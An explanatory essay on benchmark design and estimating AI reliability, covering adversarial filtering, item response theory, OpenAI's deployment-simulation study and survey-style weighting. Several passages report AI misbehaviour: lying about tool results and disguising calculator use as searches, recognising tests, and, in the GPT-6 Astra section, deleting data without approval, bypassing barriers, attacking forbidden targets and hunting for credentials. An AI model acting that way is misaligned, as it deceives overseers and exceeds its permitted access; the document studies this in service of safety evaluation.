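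Models' scores on the questions then rose. According to *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki-style page on systems-analysis.ru, the best score was about 25% in mid-2025 and about 53% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. These scores come from different versions of the exam and different test conditions, so the size of each increase is uncertain, but the overall rise is far too large for those differences to explain.

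Neither end of the series measures a model's ordinary reliability. o1 was a filter model, and its 8% came from a retest on questions it had nearly all failed before, so the score doesn't mean that o1 failed 92% of what people asked it.

The 74.2% does not have that bias, because nobody used Claude Fable 5.2 as a filter. But it is still a score on expert questions that models from 2024 got wrong. It may also be close to the highest score possible on the original exam, because many of the exam's questions had faults that affected scoring.

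The 66-point rise also doesn't measure improvement in ordinary use. If one request in a thousand resembled these questions, it would raise a model's overall success rate by less than a tenth of a point. Claude Fable 5.2 is very likely more reliable than o1 in ordinary use too, but showing that requires evidence from ordinary requests.

Google plans to keep Humanity's First Exam difficult by adding questions that current models get wrong. Rojas reports that a public competition with $50,000 in prizes invites people to submit everyday questions of this kind. The winning entries are expected to shape later versions. This will delay saturation, but a lower score on a later version won't mean that models have become less reliable, because the questions will have changed to fit their current weaknesses.

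### Several filters instead of one

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, so that the penalty doesn't fall entirely on one of them. The effect depends on how the benchmark's maker combines the models' results. In the railway example, suppose the company filters with both the original filter model and X, and their failures within each skill are independent. If it keeps questions that either model fails, it gets about 181 items, of which 36% are lookups and 40% are about the notes. If it keeps only questions that both fail, it gets about 20 items, of which 90% are about the notes.

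Keeping questions that at least one filter model fails protects coverage, but it lets in many questions that are easy for the best models. Requiring every model to fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did for questions with exact answers, makes the benchmark harder but narrows its coverage further. Both approaches take more computing time than filtering with one model. Phang and colleagues add that a group of filters would still tend to keep items on which human annotators disagree, because every filter they tried did.

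### Human answers and item response theory

Another remedy is to measure difficulty by how well people do, which doesn't depend on any filter model. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes one such test, ReliabilityBench, in which people rate the difficulty of questions before models answer them. It uses 401 questions in five areas, from simple arithmetic to science, with 27 wordings of each. The human data came from 189 residents of the United States and Britain and lacks the individual details needed for separate comparisons by group, such as older and younger people. Human ratings also can't predict every model failure, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models.

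Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts people and models on one scale. It uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the test-takers together. In the version that Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) use in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

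Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If γ is 2, the chance is 88% for a test-taker one unit more skilled and 12% for one who is one unit less skilled. If γ is close to zero, skill makes almost no difference. Sung and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Such a question may have the same success rate as a hard but clear one, and γ helps to tell them apart.

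From these estimates they calculate AdvScore, a measure of whether a question is harder for models than for people:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The term δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people and lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous, while κ, equal to 1 − e^(−γ), raises the score of questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A dataset's AdvScore is the average score of its questions.

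| Dataset | Type of item | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Questions written against models | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Questions written against models | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to check | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Two of the four "adversarial" datasets were easier for models than for people. Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score started highest and then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been below zero since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, but Sung and colleagues built that dataset and rewarded its writers according to AdvScore, so it had an advantage on this measure.

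Benchmarks on which people outperform models have since become much harder to find. Faisal reports that even on Humanity's First Exam, whose makers looked for questions that are easy for people and hard for models, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. A benchmark on which models beat people may still reveal failures that matter, so a negative AdvScore isn't a good reason to discard it.

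This form of item response theory also gives each test-taker a single skill number. In the railway example, model X is better than Y at the notes but much worse at lookups, and no single value of β can represent both facts. The method can estimate how a model does on questions removed from the benchmark only by assuming that the curve fitted to the hard questions also holds for the removed ones.

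### Reporting accuracy by difficulty

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty. If R(h) is the accuracy on items of difficulty h, and p(h) is the share of items at that level, the overall accuracy is the sum of p(h) × R(h) over all levels. Making a larger share of the items hard changes p(h), but if R(h) stays the same, anyone who knows the original shares can use them in the sum to recover the original score.

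Suppose a benchmark is 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, and a model scores 99%, 90% and 60% on the three levels. Its overall score is 72.9%. If the original mix was 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the same model would score 95.7% on it.

They tested the idea on three image collections, sorting the images into five levels of difficulty by how often earlier systems had misclassified each one. They then made harder versions of the collections by adding more of the difficult images. One network scored 69.1% on a harder version of CIFAR-10. Reweighting its results gave an estimate of 76.4% for the original, where it scored 76.7%. The largest error they point to was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the estimate was 78.8% and the measured score was 75.0%. In that harder version, they had also evened out the number of hard images in each class, so these images were no longer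 typical of the hard images in the original.

Reweighting by difficulty therefore works only if the selected items at each difficulty level are a random draw from the original items at that level. Most adversarial filters break this condition. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues met it by choosing images according to the average error of many systems. A filter that keeps one model's failures instead favors items that are hard for that model in particular, even among items of equal overall difficulty. Reweighting would not correct the resulting penalty on that model, and it would not restore coverage of a missing skill if the removed items were as difficult as the ones that remain.

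Reweighting also needs some items at every difficulty level. If a filter removes all the easy items, R(h) is unknown for the easy level, which usually accounts for the largest share of ordinary use. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were never a sample of ordinary requests, and the easy ones have been filtered out, so no choice of weights can turn its scores into a success rate for ordinary requests.

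## Whether scores on selected prompts predict behaviour in ordinary use

OpenAI can run its Challenging Prompts on a model, release the model, and then count how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Nobody can make a similar check for Humanity's Last Exam. Williams and colleagues made this comparison for four models in the GPT-5 series. In seven of nine categories of forbidden content, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the selected prompts was between 60 and 1,230 times its rate in ordinary use. In the other two, its failure rate on the selected prompts was zero. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of about half of the large changes from one model to the next. Forecasts based on them were less accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor.

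The study mainly aimed to test another method, deployment simulation, which replays a representative sample of past conversations with an unreleased model. It compared this method with Challenging Prompts.

### How deployment simulation works

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers started from conversations with GPT-5.2, which was already public. The procedure has six steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the older model and pick user messages from them at random.
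2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any that turn up to the list of categories.
5. Have a grader (another language model, with fixed instructions for each category) mark every reply. The share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
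6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This sample of ordinary use covers only consumer chats without attached files, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and the coding tool Codex.

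GPT-5 Thinking graded both the real and the simulated replies. A grader that is too strict or too lenient would shift both rates in the same direction, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either rate alone. GPT-5 Thinking looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool. OpenAI has Challenging Prompts for nine of the eleven content categories and for none of the others.

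### Failure rates hundreds of times too high

The table compares GPT-5.4's two failure rates in the nine categories. The last column gives their ratio, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
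| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

In ordinary use, sexual content was the most common of the nine failures and occurred eight times as often as graphic violence. On the selected prompts, graphic violence was much more common than sexual content (16.9% against 6.7%). Harassment was more common than graphic violence on both measures. Across all nine categories, the rankings on the two measures agree fairly well for GPT-5.4, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). For the three earlier models, the correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.6.

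The ratios may differ between categories because the selection share differs, or because the model fails at different rates on requests the test leaves out. By the earlier formula for the upper limit, at most 1.6% of replies answer requests like the selected sexual-content prompts, and at most 0.08% answer requests like the selected graphic-violence prompts.

The ratio also varies between models within a category. For hate, it was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2's score would have given an estimate of about 2 hateful replies per 100,000, while the actual figure was 17.8.

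GPT-5.5's ratio for harassment, about 320, is close to GPT-5.4's, but the comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.5's rate in ordinary use, 0.056%, is a forecast from a simulation. OpenAI calls this method "still experimental". Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4. If the GPT-5.5 forecast was too low by the same factor, the model's real rate was about 0.1% and the ratio about 180. However, OpenAI expects users to see fewer such replies than it forecast, because the simulation leaves out the other safeguards around the model.

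The two rates also use different units. Challenging Prompts give one result per selected conversation, while the rate in ordinary use is a share of all replies, and each reply in a conversation is a chance to fail. If the average conversation had five replies and no conversation contained more than one failure, GPT-5.4 would have produced harassment in about 0.32% of conversations, and the ratio would fall from 330 to 66. The difference in units can explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

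### The direction of change

A developer might not need the true failure rate if the selected prompts showed whether a new model was better or worse than the last. Across the three steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 7 of these cases, and deployment simulation did so in 12. The table lists the 6 cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong. Rates in ordinary use and in simulation are per 100,000 replies.

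| Step | Category | Ordinary use | Challenging Prompts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Help with violent crime | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 |
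| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Help with violent crime | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 |

Three of the six misses were ties, in which no model failed any of the extremism prompts even though the rate in ordinary use rose by a factor of up to 17.9. Counting a tie as a miss is fair if the test is meant to warn the developer, because it gave no warning. But a tie is a sign of saturation, which harder extremism prompts might fix. Without the ties, Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the result as 92% against 54% and did not mention the ties.

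The simulation's three successes on extremism also depend on very few replies. The researchers add half a case to each count to avoid rates of zero. If each simulation replayed about 200,000 conversations, then without that half case, forecasts of 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000 correspond to roughly one and two extremist replies. One more or one fewer could have turned any of the three successes into a tie.

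The two methods are closer when smaller changes are included. Over all 27 changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Without extremism, the counts are 17 and 16 out of 24. For the step to GPT-5.4, the only one the researchers forecast without knowing the outcome, each method was right in seven of nine categories. Small changes matter less to a developer and are more likely to be noise, so the 13 large ones are the better test. Even so, the lead there is small, because it depends on five cases, three of them ties.

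The scores may miss some changes because the selected prompts mostly measure how strict a model is with borderline requests in general, which makes a change in only one category harder to detect. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose in all eight categories other than extremism, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 it fell in all eight. In ordinary use, some categories got better and others got worse at each step. Three steps are too few to be sure of this explanation, and at the third the scores did move in different directions.

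### Turning scores into forecasts

Simulation gives a failure rate directly. To get a forecast from Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues had to convert the scores, and they used the three earlier models to learn how. If *x* is a model's failure rate on the selected prompts and *q* its failure rate in ordinary use, they assumed that

log *q* = α × log *x* + β

They fitted α and β separately for each category by least squares, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's score into the fitted equation. The slope α sets how strongly the rate in ordinary use, *q*, responds to the score, *x*. Doubling *x* doubles *q* if α is 1, and raises it by about 41% if α is 0.5.

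For harassment, the three earlier models failed on 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the prompts, and produced 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 harassing replies per 100,000. The best-fitting slope is about 0.43. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the prompts, which gives a forecast of 47.6 per 100,000. This was closer to the observed rate of 63.4 than the simulation's forecast of 36.5.

Three points are very few for fitting a line. In two categories, sexual content and help with violent crime, the line has a negative slope, so a higher failure rate on the prompts predicts a lower one in ordinary use. On sexual content, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate of the three models on the prompts (3.9%) and the highest in ordinary use (88.7 per 100,000). GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of those prompts, which gave a forecast of 53.9 per 100,000 in ordinary use, less than half of the 110.2 observed.

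The next table sets the forecasts for GPT-5.4 beside the observed rates, all per 100,000 replies. The last column simply repeats GPT-5.2's rate.

| Category | Observed | From Challenging Prompts | From simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
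| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

In the median category, the forecast from Challenging Prompts was off by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the forecast from simulation and 1.4 for assuming no change. The worst errors came from the two categories in which GPT-5.4 failed none of the selected prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so these forecasts depended on the half a case that the researchers add to each count. For help with non-violent crime, the forecast was 16 times too low.

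The researchers did not score the forecasts by these factors. For a forecast *p* and *K* failures among *N* replies, they used the negative log-likelihood per reply:

−[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The score is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. Common failures get more weight, so forecasting half the true rate of sexual content raised the score for Challenging Prompts about as much as the sixteenfold error on non-violent crime did.

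By this measure, simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. Sexual content, help with non-violent crime, and extremism accounted for about 97% of its total advantage, and the two methods were almost level across the other six categories combined. Selected prompts can therefore give a reasonable forecast if a model still fails some of them and the past relationship between scores and behaviour in ordinary use holds, but nobody can tell before release whether it will.

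Williams and colleagues compared simulation with each of the other two forecasts but did not compare those two with each other. Subtracting one set of published differences from the other shows that Challenging Prompts, which applies a fit to results from the selected prompts, did worse overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates, and did better in only four of the nine categories. This result applies only to this way of converting scores into forecasts, and one based on more models or on all categories together might do better.

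### How strong the evidence for simulation is

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses, scoring rule and forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, which the researchers made after the release but before they first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

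The test of whether simulation was better than Challenging Prompts uses the difference between their scores in each of the nine categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore goes through all 512 ways of assigning plus or minus signs to the nine differences and calculates the share in which simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed. This share is the p-value, and a small one means that chance would rarely produce such a large advantage.

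| Forecasts | p-value against Challenging Prompts | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release (6 March) | 0.135 | 0.64 |
| Registered after release, before seeing outcomes (20 April) | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a programming error in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts and a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates. Both errors had favoured simulation. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, and the forecasts they made before release did not pass. Simulation is probably the better of the two methods, but this test alone is modest support for that.

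The last column is less favourable to simulation, which beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. The researchers point out that simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and that these matter most. I agree that they matter most, but the comparison is partly biased in simulation's favour, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

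The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. Much of this correlation reflects lasting differences between categories, since some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with observed rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for predictions that assume no change.

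Simulation is most useful when a rate changes sharply in a way that past data would not have suggested. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was 198 and the observed rate was 207. There are no Challenging Prompts for this behaviour, so a developer relying on them would have had no warning of the increase.

### Calculator hacking and other errors

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. This misbehaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it by running an automated search over simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so a simulation before release would probably have revealed it. However, they already knew about the behaviour when they ran the search, and it was fairly common, so the search may work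 less well for rarer misbehaviour.

The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction wrong, implying a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate in fact tripled. This one error accounts for most of the margin by which simulation did worse overall than assuming no change.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself, for example from software settings or tools that behaved differently. They also compared this replay with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of changes in what users asked. The replay caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had been perfect,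 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they used different software from the public service, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are harder to replay, because a web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model can't safely edit real files or send real messages during a test. For coding tasks, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Given access to the original conversation, the code and past responses, it imitated them well enough that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time.

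Some error would remain even with a perfect replay. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more during the weeks one model was public than it changed between that model and the next. While a model is public, OpenAI adjusts the instructions it receives, and users' requests also change. A test of the model alone can't account for either change in advance.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Models may be recognising simulations more often, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

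### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) said that the company was using Challenging Prompts for launch decisions, although its study had found that they predicted behaviour less well than simulation did. This can make sense because the study's simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a launch decision may depend on a rarer but very harmful failure. OpenAI recommends targeted tests for rare, severe risks and simulation for the problems that users are likely to meet.

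The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes both kinds of test. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. OpenAI also simulated its own staff using Astra on 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, a reduction of 53%. Milder misbehaviour fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

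Tests designed to tempt the models into breaking restrictions showed larger improvements. In one, Sol tried to get around a barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a reduction of 70%. In another, which used only the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. These tests and the simulation measure different behaviours, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but Astra behaved better than Sol in all of them. The hacking test alone might suggest that the problem had gone. In the simulation, however, Astra still seriously misbehaved in about one task in 1,600, and one kind of misbehaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, was more common than with Sol.

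OpenAI kept a section on Challenging Prompts in both October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). No outside group appears to have repeated the study. All its authors worked on it for OpenAI, which sells the models and wrote the rules for selecting prompts and the instructions for graders. They published corrections that weakened their own result, which counts in their favour. Outsiders can apply the method to public chat data, though the results are less accurate, but only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to check its figures for ordinary use.

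## How to estimate ordinary reliability when some test items are selected

A random sample of conversations gives an unbiased failure rate, but it contains few hard conversations, and a developer may have good reasons to test more of those. The developer can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, but it has to record how it chose each conversation, test some of the discarded ones, and weight each group by its share of ordinary use. Survey researchers do the same when they interview extra people from a small group and then give each of their answers less weight.

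The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the population, for example every conversation with the current model in one month.
2. Run the filter on the whole population, and keep the conversations it rejects as well as those it flags.
3. Draw conversations at random from both groups, and record each one's chance of selection.
4. Run the new model on both samples and mark the replies with the same grader.
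5. Divide each failure by its conversation's chance of selection, add up the results, and divide the total by the size of the population.

The fifth step is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

R̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of conversations in the population, and the sum runs over the tested ones. The value yᵢ is 1 if the model fails on conversation i and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the conversation's chance of selection. A conversation with a one-in-four chance of selection therefore counts as four conversations. If the model's replies vary, yᵢ can be the share of tries on which it fails.

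The estimate is right on average because each conversation enters the test with probability πᵢ and, if selected, adds yᵢ / πᵢ to the sum, so its expected contribution is yᵢ. This works only if every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero. If some kind of request has no chance of selection, its failures are missing from the sum, and weighting can't correct for them.

A poor filter wastes tests but doesn't bias the result. In the earlier example of a model that fails on 5% of all items, its failure rate on a retest was 37% on the 5,000 selected items and 3.3% on the 95,000 discarded ones. Weighting these rates by 5% and 95% gives the true rate of 5%. Nearly two thirds of the failures come from the discarded items.

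### A worked example

Suppose a filter flags 2% of 100,000 conversations as likely to cause trouble. The developer tests 500 of the flagged conversations and 3,000 of the others.

| Group | Conversations | Tested | Each test counts as | Failures | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 90 (18%) | 360 |
| Others | 98,000 | 3,000 | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 360 failures in 100,000 conversations, or 0.36%. A benchmark made only of flagged conversations would have given a failure rate of 18%, 50 times as high. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 2.6% (90 out of 3,500), about seven times as high as the estimate.

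Finding no failures among 3,000 conversations doesn't mean the other 98,000 contain none. If the failure rate in that group is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. For more than about 30 tests, the limit is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

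With 3,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.1%, or 98 failures among the 98,000. The total could therefore be near 0.46%.

The flagged group's 18% also has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, but the group is only 2% of the population, so this moves the total by less than 0.07 points either way. The other group could add almost 0.1 points. With both groups at their upper limits, the total would be about 0.53%.

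Most of the uncertainty about unknown failures comes from the conversations that an adversarially filtered benchmark would have excluded. The developer has 90 failures from the flagged group to read, but any failures in the other group could be of a kind nobody has seen. Suppose the developer can run 1,500 more tests. If it uses them on the rest of the flagged group, it will know that group's results almost exactly, but the other group could still add 0.1 points. If it uses them on the other group and again finds no failures, that figure falls to 0.065.

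Drug regulators face the same problem when no patient in a trial experienced a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance calls for the rule of three in such cases, and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, the 0.46% is an upper limit and shouldn't replace the estimate of 0.36%.

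*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In tests of a language model, thoroughness depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would from a grader that misses none, and the limit for the second group doubles to 0.2%.

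False alarms distort the estimate even more. A grader that wrongly marks one reply in 1,000 as a failure would report about three false failures among the 3,000. Each would count as nearly 33, so together they would raise the estimate from 0.36% to 0.46%. Human checks therefore matter most in the lightly sampled group.

The method still saves a lot of work. If the unflagged group really has almost no failures, a simple random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to match the precision of these 3,500. The method saves less work if the filter misses many failures. If one in 2,000 unflagged conversations led to a failure, that group would add more sampling error than the flagged group.

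A developer can also use user complaints as the filter, as long as it knows how many conversations drew complaints and tests a random sample of those that didn't. Ordinary reliability can't be estimated this way from Humanity's Last Exam, because retries make each question's chance of selection unknown and the candidate questions didn't come from ordinary use.

### More conversations or more tries

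A developer with a fixed budget must also decide whether to test many conversations once each or fewer conversations several times each. The choice depends on whether the developer wants to measure what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of test questions, or generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions.

This example uses the same model with a budget of 3,000 tries. The model has a 5% failure rate, and its chance of failing varies widely from item to item.

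| Design | Standard error for these items | Standard error for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, ten tries each | 0.32 points | 0.80 points |
| 3,000 items, one try each | 0.32 points | 0.40 points |

Both designs measure the fixed set equally well. Spreading the tries over 3,000 items halves the error in the population estimate, because repeated tries on the same item give no information about items outside the test. A developer who reports the 0.32 from the first design as the uncertainty about ordinary use understates that uncertainty by a factor of 2.5.

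NIST found that evaluators often report an average without saying whether it measures accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or across the wider population of similar questions. Its February 2026 report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which resemble item response theory and treat the questions as a sample from that population. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach gave similar estimates of accuracy across the population to simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, which the method offers some ways to check.

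The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated tries at the same question. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. A model tended to get a given table problem consistently right or wrong, while its answers to the same logic problem varied more from try to try. Retesting therefore matters more for the logic problems, since a single failure there is weaker evidence that the model will fail again.

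NIST's results also suggest caution about relying on people's guesses of which items are hard. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. Grouping items by such labels would still give an unbiased estimate after weighting, but it might only slightly reduce the number of tests needed.

None of this corrects for selection. In the worked example, the margin of error around the flagged group's 18% runs from about 15% to 21%, far above 0.36%. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a separate draft guide to voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The choice of benchmark matters most here because it determines which population the margin of error applies to.

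### Failures too rare for a random sample

In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI set a threshold for how common a new type of misbehaviour had to be for their audit of about 700,000 conversations to catch it. The threshold was 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten. A type has to appear 20 times on average for its chance of appearing fewer than ten times to be 0.5%, and 20 in 700,000 is one in 35,000.

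The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, 0.0004%, but only if a single case were enough for the audit to detect the failure. That is realistic for a known failure with its own grader, but optimistic for one that nobody has thought of. Even the higher threshold assumes that ten appearances guarantee discovery, which is untested for most kinds of misbehaviour. A failure just below that threshold would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

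Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest that future simulations oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the resulting bias, as in the worked example.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a filter can find the 1% of conversations where all such failures happen. Within that 1%, the failure rate is one in 1,000. Testing 10,000 of these conversations yields about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. A random sample would need a million conversations to yield as many.

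Suppose the filter catches only half of these failures, and the developer tests another 10,000 conversations from the remaining 99%. About 95% of the time, this second sample contains no failures and the estimate is around half the true rate. The other 5% of the time, it usually contains one failure, which counts as 99 failures per million conversations and raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The estimator is right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will most likely be falsely reassured. The upper limit is still a useful warning, because 10,000 conversations without a failure can't rule out a total failure rate about 30 times the true one.

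### Forecasting the worst queries

Extrapolation is another way to learn about failures that don't appear in a test because it is too small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats it often enough. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can therefore have a measurable risk of failure even if the model has never failed on it.

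The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test, take the ten highest, and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend it to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

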